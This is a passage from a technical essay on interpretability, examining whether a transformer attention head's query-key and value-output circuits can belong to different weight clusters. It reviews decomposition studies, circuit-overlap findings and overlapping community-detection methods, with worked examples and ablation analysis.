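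The damaging combinations prevent a misleading result when two subcomponents cancel each other out. Removing both has no effect, but removing only one does, so the method counts both as important.

The model had about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which about 205 on average mattered at a given token. In the second attention layer, which Bushnaq and colleagues study most closely, the queries had 15 subcomponents, the keys 48, the values 226 and the outputs 97. The layer has far more subcomponents for carrying content than for forming queries, so a one-to-one match between QK jobs and OV jobs is unlikely.

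The decomposition is only approximate. Using every subcomponent raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.72, but using only those with non-zero importance raised it to 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A longer search for damaging combinations also broke the decomposition almost completely, so although its units are good candidates for the model's real parts, they have not been established as such.

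### How far the subcomponents spread

None of the layer's query or key subcomponents lies entirely in one head, and most have some weight in all six. Bushnaq and colleagues call this weak evidence that the heads share computations, and there are two further reasons for caution. The penalty counts one subcomponent that spans six heads once but six single-head subcomponents six times, so it favours spreading a subcomponent across heads whenever they read the same direction. Weight norms also depend on the relative scale of a head's queries and keys, which can change without affecting what the head computes.

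Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also measure how query and key subcomponents interact. Suppose a query subcomponent reads direction v and writes u into the queries, while a key subcomponent reads v′ and writes u′ into the keys. For head h and two tokens t positions apart, the static measure is

static strength = ± ‖v‖ ‖v′‖ · (uₕᵀ R_t u′ₕ)

where uₕ and u′ₕ are the sections for that head and R_t is the rotation that rotary position embeddings apply at distance t. The sign records whether the pair usually raises or lowers the attention score. It comes from the average activations of the two subcomponents on text, and everything else comes from the weights. To compare heads, which have separate softmaxes, Bushnaq and colleagues subtract each head's average strength and divide by its standard deviation.

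The data-dependent measure replaces the lengths of v and v′ with what the subcomponents read at the two tokens:

contribution to the score = (v · xᵢ)(v′ · xⱼ) · (uₕᵀ R_t u′ₕ)

The head's score is the sum of this product over all pairs of subcomponents, divided by √d. If the bracket is 0.5 and the two readings are 2 and 3, the pair adds 3 to the sum. If the key reading is 0, the pair adds nothing, though its static strength is unchanged.

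The static measure is close to what a weight graph needs, because it gives one number for each pair, head and distance. It also doesn't change when we rotate or stretch a head's channels, because the changes to uₕ and u′ₕ cancel. But its nodes are subcomponents, and finding them requires text and a separate training run. The measure also describes edges within the QK circuit, so it doesn't provide a coupling edge between QK and OV.

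### Attention to recent tokens

One head in this layer looks like a textbook previous-token head, with around 60% of its attention on the token before. Several other heads also attend substantially to that token. A single pair of subcomponents, one query and one key, appears to be responsible in all of them. The query subcomponent matters at 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent at 99.8%, so the pair is almost always active. Its static strength is high at short distances and weak or negative at long ones. If the query and key readings were the same at every token, the pair's contribution would depend only on distance, as required for attending to the previous token regardless of its content.

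Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. These results are much better evidence of a shared job than the weight norms are.

But the heads appear to copy different information from those recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads' OV circuits read from, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary. The overlap was about what they would expect by chance, or slightly lower. They describe these effects as very weak, but the simplest reading is that several heads share one way of choosing tokens but copy different content from them. A graph could represent this with one QK node joined to several OV nodes. A split graph separates the circuits but gives each head its own QK node, so it still divides the shared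 job among heads.

The same query subcomponent also takes part in another behaviour. Paired with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and", it directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. This pair, too, acts in most of the layer's heads, including the previous-token head, over distances that vary by head. The previous-token head therefore has at least two jobs, both of which it shares with other heads. The two behaviours use the same query subcomponent and differ only in the key subcomponent, which a graph with a single node for queries and keys can't show.

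### Two ways of matching, similar content

The third behaviour that Bushnaq and colleagues study is more selective. A query subcomponent that responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems" interacts with two key subcomponents. One responds to "it", and the other responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The two query-key pairs help the model detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". Both pairs work mainly in one head and to a lesser extent in a second, so this behaviour is much less spread out across heads than attention to recent tokens.

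The query subcomponent responds to most linking verbs, but it is causally important mainly when one of the matching words comes earlier. After "he" or "they", it usually activates strongly but has little causal importance. A query has no effect without a suitable key, which is one reason to keep the query and key in the same node.

The pairs have similar OV circuits. The same four value subcomponents are the most likely to matter when either key matters, and a fifth is associated only with the "there" key. This evidence comes from which parts matter together, not from an experiment on the values, but it suggests that the two ways of matching largely share the same copying mechanism.

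Attention to recent tokens and the detection of linking verbs both support separating QK from OV, because one way of matching can serve several kinds of content and several ways of matching can serve the same kind. These examples give less support to splitting each head into exactly one QK node and one OV node, because in the head where the linking-verb pairs are strongest, a single QK node would merge two detectors.

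### Directions inside one head

A simpler way to look for several jobs in one head is to take the singular value decomposition of its QK or OV product, which requires only the head's weights.

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) split the QK product of each head in GPT-2 small into 64 components and study them on the task of choosing between two names. Each component adds a positive or negative number to the attention score for a pair of tokens. To find the components that matter, they discard as noise the largest set whose contributions add up to zero or less. For example, if the contributions are 6, 3, 2, −1 and −2, they discard the last three, which add up to −1, and keep 6 and 3.

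Typically 20 or fewer components remained, and often only two or three. The analysis covered only cases where a head gave more than half its attention to one token. The set of components also depended on the input, so the same head used different directions for different pairs of tokens. We would expect this from a head that does several jobs at different times, but the head could also be doing a single job, such as matching names, that uses different directions for different names.

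In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) apply singular value decomposition to QK and OV separately. To learn which directions a task needs, they multiply each singular value by a mask between 0 and 1 and train the masks to preserve the model's predictions while keeping as few directions as possible. On the name task, only a small share of the directions in the name-mover heads contributed meaningfully. They conclude that these heads contain several overlapping subfunctions, though some directions were hard to interpret.

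A sparse mask on one task shows that the task doesn't need the rest of the head. To show that the head has several jobs, a researcher would also have to find another task that needs the unused directions.

When Ahmad and colleagues mask an OV direction, they keep the leftover part and feed it information from an altered prompt, so that later layers still receive realistic input. They don't do this for QK, because the leftover part would be a second way of comparing tokens inside a single softmax, and the two would interfere. So a researcher can divide an OV circuit into parts that act side by side, but has to consider the parts of a QK circuit together.

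Singular directions are not always unique. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of their directions is equally valid. For example, suppose the QK product is the identity on two coordinates and both tokens have the values (1, 0) there. The standard directions contribute 1 and 0 to the score, while directions rotated by 45 degrees contribute 0.5 each, so whether the head appears to use one direction or two depends on an arbitrary choice. Singular directions must also be at right angles to each other, but the directions a head uses for its different jobs need not be. Goodfire's subcomponents don't have this restriction.

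### Heads that appear in several circuits

Another approach is to find the circuits for different tasks and count how many parts they share. Li and Subramani (2026) did this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They treated each attention head and each feed-forward block as one component. They kept the top 10% of components for each prompt, then defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of its prompts.

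With one method of scoring components, the circuits for two different tasks shared on average 56% of their combined components, and removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second scoring method, the difference was 5.4 points. When Li and Subramani used individual feed-forward neurons as units instead, the differences with the two methods were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

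It would be wrong to conclude from this that most heads do many jobs, because feed-forward blocks account for much of the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits had 17 components in common, of which 14 were feed-forward blocks and only three were heads. Yet the published circuit sizes imply that each task's circuit contained roughly 30 to 45 heads. The heads therefore varied much more from task to task than the feed-forward blocks did. (Three is still far more than chance would give, since six random selections of that size from the model's 672 heads would almost never have even one head in common.)

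One of the three shared heads is an attention sink, which mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text. The other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the task. Each of these heads may have one general job that many tasks need, so appearing in several circuits doesn't prove that a head has several jobs. Appearing in only one circuit doesn't prove that a head is specialised either. When Li and Subramani removed components that were in one task's circuit but not another's, the removal generally hurt other tasks about as much as the intended one. Addition was the exception, where the removal eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

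Related tasks can share many more heads. Li and Subramani cite a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick in which a circuit for the name task in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its heads with one for a task about coloured objects. A shared algorithm could explain that overlap, but it is harder to explain overlap between addition and science questions that way.

The circuits depend heavily on the scoring method. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared 23% of their combined components, a smaller overlap than one of the methods found between circuits for two different tasks. One reason may be that the second method treats attention patterns as constants when it traces effects backwards, so it would miss a previous-token head's contribution to an induction head. The study doesn't divide attention heads into smaller units, so it can't show whether QK or OV circuits would be more specific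 to a task than whole heads.

### Heads with a clear speciality

Some heads have recognisable, repeatable roles. Olsson and colleagues describe the induction pattern as universal, meaning that different models develop it independently, and argue that the heads' QK and OV circuits are universal too. This similarity across models would be surprising if the boundaries between heads were unrelated to how computation is organised within models.

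Makou and colleagues provide more recent evidence, from their copying task, that models rely on the same heads to copy common and rare words. They looked for a core that recurred in the circuits for both. This core included every head they labelled as an induction head in Pythia-1b, and seven of the eight in Pythia-410m. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it included all 25 heads that attended to the correct answer in the way induction heads do.

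These results show that models reliably use certain heads for a given job, but they don't rule out those heads doing other jobs. The tests use repeated words, so they provide little evidence about what an induction head does in text without repetition. Goodfire's previous-token head passes the usual test for its type but also attends to syntax boundaries.

Heads may also be less reliable units in the middle of a network. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compares training runs that start from different random weights. Heads in the middle layers varied most between runs, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. This fits the factored-process study, where the task determines the heads' total contribution but not how it is divided among them. In deeper layers, the unstable heads mattered more to the model than other heads in the same layer, so researchers can't ignore them.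 Weight decay made heads considerably more stable.

A single head is still practical to study. Anthropic's researchers, for example, built a tool for studying individual heads, which *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compares to earlier tools for viewing neurons and features. Some heads are specialised, which is a good reason to keep head labels in a graph even if heads aren't its smallest nodes.

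### Do the two circuits serve different jobs?

A head's QK and OV circuits can read different information and still serve one job, as they do in an induction head. But they can differ in how much they depend on context. Adler and colleagues distinguish two ways a head can depart from its average behaviour, by attending to unusual tokens or by carrying information that earlier layers have adapted to the context. Induction heads depart mainly through attention, because they attend to a token based on the pattern around it rather than which word it is. Some heads in the name task depart mainly through content, because they move information about the name that isn't repeated. A whole-head graph gives both kinds of head the same structure, whereas a split graph can record each effect separately.

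Even then, what an OV circuit's output means can depend on the QK circuit. The blog post *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* studies a one-layer model with two heads that must combine information from several tokens. The heads appear to use their QK circuits as nested if-else statements. For example, a head might attend to "red" if it is present and to "blue" only if "red" is absent. When this head copies "blue", its output also signals to later layers that "red" is absent, although the OV circuit did not get that information from any token. Separate nodes would not show this dependence unless the graph also had a coupling edge.

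None of these studies measures how often a head's QK and OV circuits belong to different clusters. A direct test would divide the residual coordinates into clusters without using the heads, then find the cluster that holds most of each circuit's squared weight. The result would need a baseline, because independent circuits usually fall in different clusters by chance. With four equally likely clusters, they would differ in 75% of heads, so a measured rate of 50% would be evidence that the two circuits tend to share a cluster.

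## Can one head belong to two clusters?

Every clusterability score so far has used one cluster label per node. Under this rule, the example head scores 0.5 whether it joins cluster A, where its query and key weights connect, or cluster B, where its value and output weights connect. Some trained heads seem to do several jobs, so a rule that lets a head join both clusters might describe such heads better.

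*A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (Pozo Montaño and Taboh, 2026) defines three ways to assign nodes to clusters. In a disjoint assignment, every node belongs to exactly one cluster. In an overlapping assignment, at least one node belongs to several. In a fuzzy assignment, each node has a degree of membership between 0 and 1 in every cluster, and these degrees add up to 1. The normalised cut and the clusterability score both need a disjoint assignment, and spectral clustering always produces one.

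Simply making the head a full member of both clusters doesn't work. If an edge counts as internal whenever its two ends share a cluster, the example head's score rises to 1, but so does the score of any network whose nodes all join every cluster. Fuzzy measures can have a similar problem. Pozo Montaño and Taboh report that Benati and colleagues found that one such measure favoured clusters containing almost every node.

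### Dividing a head's membership

Fuzzy membership limits this by making a head give up some of its membership in A to gain membership in B. Let uᵢₘ be node i's membership in cluster m. An edge can then count according to how much the memberships of its two ends overlap:

sᵢⱼ = Σₘ uᵢₘ uⱼₘ

C = Σ wᵢⱼ² sᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ²

where both sums in C run over the edges. When every membership is 0 or 1, this is the same score as before. *Overlapping modularity at the critical point of k-clique percolation* (2013) describes a similar change to modularity, a score that compares the share of edges inside clusters with the share expected by chance. It credits the idea to Nepusz and colleagues.

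Give the example head a membership of p in A and 1 − p in B, and leave the coordinates' labels alone. Its edges to coordinates 1 and 2 each count as p, and its edges to coordinates 3 and 4 each count as 1 − p, so

C = (p + p + (1 − p) + (1 − p)) / 4 = 0.5

A half-and-half head scores 0.5, and so does every other mixture.

Other ways of combining memberships don't help. Pozo Montaño and Taboh list the product, the maximum and the average as options for a fuzzy modularity score by Nicosia and colleagues. Unlike clusterability, that score subtracts a chance baseline. In clusterability, the average would count every edge as fully internal, because the averages of two nodes' memberships always add up to 1 across clusters. The maximum would count an edge between two clusters twice as much as an edge inside one.

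### Why a hard label is always at least as good

The example head is a special case because its weight is evenly balanced. For any other head, let gₘ be the total squared weight of its edges to cluster m. With its neighbours' memberships fixed, the head's contribution to the numerator of C is

Σₘ uₘ gₘ

where uₘ is the head's membership in cluster m. This is linear in the memberships. Because they add up to 1, it is also a weighted average of the gₘ, which can't be larger than the largest of them. If a head has squared weight 5 in A and 3 in B, for example, a half-and-half membership contributes 4, while full membership in A contributes 5. (If the neighbours have soft memberships, each edge's squared weight is divided among the clusters accordingly, and the argument still holds.)

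*Continuous Relaxation of MAP Inference* (Lê-Huu and Paragios, 2018) proves a general version for Markov random fields, which score a labelling by adding up terms for small groups of nodes. When all other labels are fixed, the score is linear in one node's memberships, so some hard label is always among the best choices. *LPQP for MAP* (2012) describes the same property for models with terms for pairs of nodes.

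Clusterability is also a sum over pairs, and its denominator doesn't depend on the memberships. We can therefore start from any soft assignment and give each node its best hard label in turn without lowering C. So the best soft assignment of a whole network never has a higher C than the best hard one. This also applies to a split graph with a coupling edge, because the edge joins two different nodes.

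However, updating one node at a time doesn't always find the best hard assignment. The example head can be split into a QK node and an OV node, joined by a coupling edge of weight 2. If both nodes start in a third cluster that contains none of their coordinates, only the coupling edge is internal, so C is 4/8, or 0.5. Moving either node alone to its own cluster lowers C to 0.25, but moving both to A raises it to 0.75. Lê-Huu and Paragios also report that this kind of update performs worse than some other search methods.

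The argument depends on memberships adding up to 1. Pozo Montaño and Taboh describe a method by Tsung and colleagues that lets a shared node's total membership exceed 1, to make overlaps easier to find. With a membership of 0.75 in each cluster, the example head would score 0.75. But the improvement comes entirely from the extra membership, so the score depends on how much the researcher allows.

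Soft memberships may still be useful during training, because gradient descent can change them gradually. The derivative of C with respect to a weight w is 2w(s − C)/S, where s is the overlap for that weight's edge and S is the total squared weight. For an example head that belongs half to each cluster, s and C are both 0.5, so the regulariser doesn't change any of the four weights. If the head had a hard label of A, the regulariser would shrink its value and output weights.

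This balance is unstable, though. If the query weight grows slightly for some other reason, A has more of the head's weight, so shifting the head's membership towards A raises C. The regulariser then enlarges the weights in A further. Soft memberships therefore only postpone the choice of cluster, although a later choice may be less arbitrary than one based on random starting weights.

### Clustering edges instead of nodes

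*Link communities reveal multi-scale complexity in networks* (Ahn, Bagrow and Lehmann, 2009) assigns clusters to edges instead of nodes. Each edge belongs to one cluster, and a node belongs to every cluster its edges belong to. The reasoning comes from social networks, where a person has relatives, colleagues and friends, but two people are often linked for one main reason.

For the example head, the query and key edges go to A and the value and output edges go to B, so the head belongs to both. The method tries to find such groups without being told where they are:

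1. Compare two edges that share a node by looking at their other ends. Their similarity is the number of nodes in both ends' neighbourhoods, divided by the number in either. A neighbourhood includes the node itself.
2. Merge the most similar edges first, and continue until all the edges are in one cluster.
3. Choose the stage with the highest partition density.

For a cluster with m edges that touch n nodes, the density is

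D = (m − (n − 1)) / (n(n − 1)/2 − (n − 1))

This value is 0 if the edges form a tree (a connected graph with no loops) and 1 if they join every pair of nodes. The partition density is the average of this value over all clusters, weighted by each cluster's number of edges.

On its own, the whole-head graph of the example head doesn't contain enough information for this method. Each coordinate's only neighbour is the head, so every pair of edges has a similarity of 1/3, and all four edges merge at once. The rest of the network has to supply the difference. Add one neuron connected to coordinates 1 and 2, and another connected to coordinates 3 and 4. The head's edges to coordinates 1 and 2 now have a similarity of 1/2, while its edges to coordinates 1 and 3 have a similarity of only 1/5. The merging goes through three stages:

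| Edges merge if their similarity is at least | Clusters of edges | Partition density |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 1/5 | 1 | 0.13 |

The middle stage has the highest density. It has two clusters, one containing all the edges to coordinates 1 and 2 and the other containing all the edges to coordinates 3 and 4, and the head belongs to both.

This calculation ignores the sizes of the weights. In a real weight graph, almost every weight is non-zero, so nearly all neighbourhoods would look the same. Ahn and colleagues give a version for weighted edges that compares lists of edge weights instead of sets of neighbours. A whole-head graph would also need separate query, key and value edges. Otherwise a coordinate that both the query and the value read would have a single edge to the head, and that edge could belong to only one cluster.

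Ahn and colleagues compared their method, link communities, with three methods that cluster nodes, on 11 networks including protein interactions, word associations and phone calls. They judged the clusters against independent descriptions of the nodes, and link communities had the best overall score on every network. But the score included the average number of clusters per node, which favours methods that allow overlap. None of the networks was a weight graph, so the result is weak evidence about attention heads.

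Edge clusters can be converted to fuzzy memberships. A node with five edges in A and three in B has memberships of 5/8 and 3/8. Ahn and colleagues usually prefer to call such a node a full member of both, because a person who belongs to several groups is still a full member of their family. Full membership fits the example head, which does all its matching in A and all its copying in B.

### Splitting the head into copies

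Another way to allow overlap is to replace a node with several copies and divide its edges among them. If the example head gets one copy for each cluster of edges, the copies are the QK and OV nodes of the split graph.

The two approaches can divide other heads differently. If a head does one complete job in A and another in B, clustering the edges finds where to divide it and would ideally produce a copy for each job. The split graph fixes the division into QK and OV nodes in advance, so each node would contain part of both jobs.

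A head with a copy in every cluster can always score 1, even if its weights are random. The same is true if every weight has its own node, or if each edge takes the label of its coordinate. The score would need a penalty for each extra copy, and the graph would need coupling edges between the copies.

### Mixed-membership block models

*Mixed Membership Stochastic Blockmodels* (Airoldi, Blei and colleagues, 2007) models how a graph with overlapping groups could arise. Each node has a membership weight for each group, and its weights add up to 1. For each pair of nodes, the model draws a group for each node at random according to that node's weights, and the two groups determine the probability of an edge. A node can therefore act as a member of group A with one neighbour and of group B with another.

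They tried the model on a survey of relationships among 18 novice monks. The three groups the model found matched the main factions an anthropologist had observed in the monastery. Two of the monks the anthropologist had described as waverers also had uncertain memberships in the model.

For the example head, assume that an edge always appears when both nodes pick the same group and never when they pick different ones. If the coordinates' groups are fixed and the head has membership p in A, the probability of all four edges is

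p · p · (1 − p) · (1 − p)

This is 0 for a hard label and largest when p is 0.5, where it is 1/16. The block model therefore gives its highest score to a head split evenly between the two clusters, while clusterability gives every split the same score. Clusterability adds the edges, so a hard label loses only the edges that cross between clusters, whereas the block model multiplies the edges' probabilities, so one impossible edge makes the whole product zero.

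A simpler score can borrow this property by using logarithms. If we choose memberships to maximise

Σₘ gₘ log uₘ

the best membership in each cluster is that cluster's share of the head's squared weight. With squared weight 5 in A and 3 in B, the memberships are 5/8 and 3/8, the same as counting equal edges. Divided by the total squared weight, the best value of this score is minus the entropy of the head's weight across clusters. The entropy is 0 for a head in a single cluster and log 2, about 0.69, for the example head. It is smooth enough to use as a penalty in training. But minimising it would push heads towards a single cluster, so it describes overlap without encouraging it.

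### Which methods could guide training?

A training loss has to change smoothly with the weights and mustn't be perfect for every network. Applied to the example head, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Clusters of the example head | Use as a training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Soft membership | Any mixture of A and B | Easy, but tends towards hard labels |
| Link communities | A and B | Not directly, because merging happens in discrete steps |
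| Split graph | QK node in A, OV node in B | Easy, but needs a coupling weight |
| Mixed-membership block model | Half A, half B | Possible, but only with an approximation |

A researcher could still use link communities as labels by clustering the edges every few hundred training steps and, in between, penalising weights that don't fit the current clusters. Ahn and colleagues suggest optimising partition density directly with simulated annealing, a random search, but this doesn't provide a gradient for the weights either.

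The full block model is harder to use. Airoldi and colleagues developed it for graphs whose edges are either present or absent, though they explain how to extend it to other kinds of edge. Calculating the exact probability of a graph is intractable even for small graphs, so they fit an approximation with extra parameters for every pair of nodes. Because the weights change during training, a researcher would have to keep refitting the approximation.

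The split graph is therefore the most practical of the four for letting a head's matching and copying belong to different clusters.

### Removing one of the head's clusters

If the example head belongs to both A and B, removing either cluster removes part of the head. Removing A zeroes the query and key weights, which deletes the QK circuit. Removing B zeroes the value and output weights, which deletes the OV circuit. Each removal zeroes two weights of the same size, but the effects are very different.

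*explaining the transformer circuits framework by example*, a post on the forum LessWrong, writes a transformer's output as a sum of paths. The OV product is a factor in every path through a head, so without it the head writes nothing. The QK product appears only inside the softmax. Without it, all the scores are equal, but the attention weights still add up to 1. With n visible tokens, each gets a weight of 1/n, and the head writes

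output = (1/n) Σⱼ W_OV xⱼ

which is the average of what it would copy from each token.

In the earlier two-token setting, the source token has a value of 1 and the destination token has a value of 0, so the average is 0.5:

| Query | Normal output | Output without the QK circuit | Output without the OV circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
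| 2 | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0 |

With a query of 2, deleting the QK circuit lowers the output from 0.881 to 0.5. With a query of −10, deleting it raises the output from almost zero to 0.5. The output had been so low because the head was attending to the destination token, which has nothing to copy. Removing cluster A therefore activates the head. Real heads that attend mostly to an uninformative token, such as the marker at the start of a text, could respond in the same way.

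The effect of deleting the QK circuit also depends on the length of the text. If we add 98 tokens like the destination token and set the query to 10, the head gives the source token nearly all its attention and writes 0.996. Without the QK circuit, it divides its attention equally among the 100 tokens and writes only 0.01. Deleting the circuit can therefore remove nearly all of a head's output when the useful token is rare. The deletion has no effect at the first token of a text, which can attend only to itself.

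A researcher who wants to delete one circuit should also leave shared key and value matrices unchanged. Setting the head's own query weights to zero makes its attention uniform (if the queries have no biases), and setting its own output weights to zero makes its output zero.

### What the asymmetry means for independence

Golechha and colleagues want disjoint clusters that researchers can study independently. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) uses a functional standard, under which researchers should be able to manipulate each function without disturbing the others. The paper tests proposed divisions by ablation to distinguish real modules from statistical artefacts.

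The example head meets this standard in only one direction. It writes only to coordinate 4, in cluster B, so removing B can't affect A through this head. But removing A affects B, because the head then writes a different number to coordinate 4. A researcher who removed only B would find A intact and might wrongly conclude that the clusters were independent. Neuroscientists avoid this mistake by looking for a *double dissociation*, in which damaging either of two parts impairs that part's function and spares the other's.

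The two clusters can also depend on each other. In the earlier head whose two jobs prefer different tokens, each token gets half the attention. If one job is in A and the other in B, deleting A's query and key weights raises the attention on B's preferred token from 0.5 to 0.88, and deleting B's has the same effect on A's preferred token. Each job therefore changes what the other copies, even though no weight joins the two clusters.

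Even a test in both directions can miss the dependence if it uses only averages across texts. Across queries of −2, 0 and 2, deleting the example head's QK circuit changes its output by +0.381, 0 and −0.381, which average to 0. The test therefore has to compare outputs on each text separately.

The size of the effect also depends on what replaces A's signal. With a query of 2, deleting the QK circuit changes the output by 0.381. Replacing the query with −2 from another text changes it by 0.762, because the head then attends strongly to the wrong token instead of dividing its attention equally. Uniform attention may also give B a mixture of values it rarely receives in normal use. If B then performs badly, the unusual input may be the cause, so a researcher should try both replacements before deciding how much B depends on A.

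Freezing the attention patterns would hide the dependence, because the head would still write 0.881 after A is removed. A test of whether B can work without A must therefore remove A and then let the model recompute its attention.
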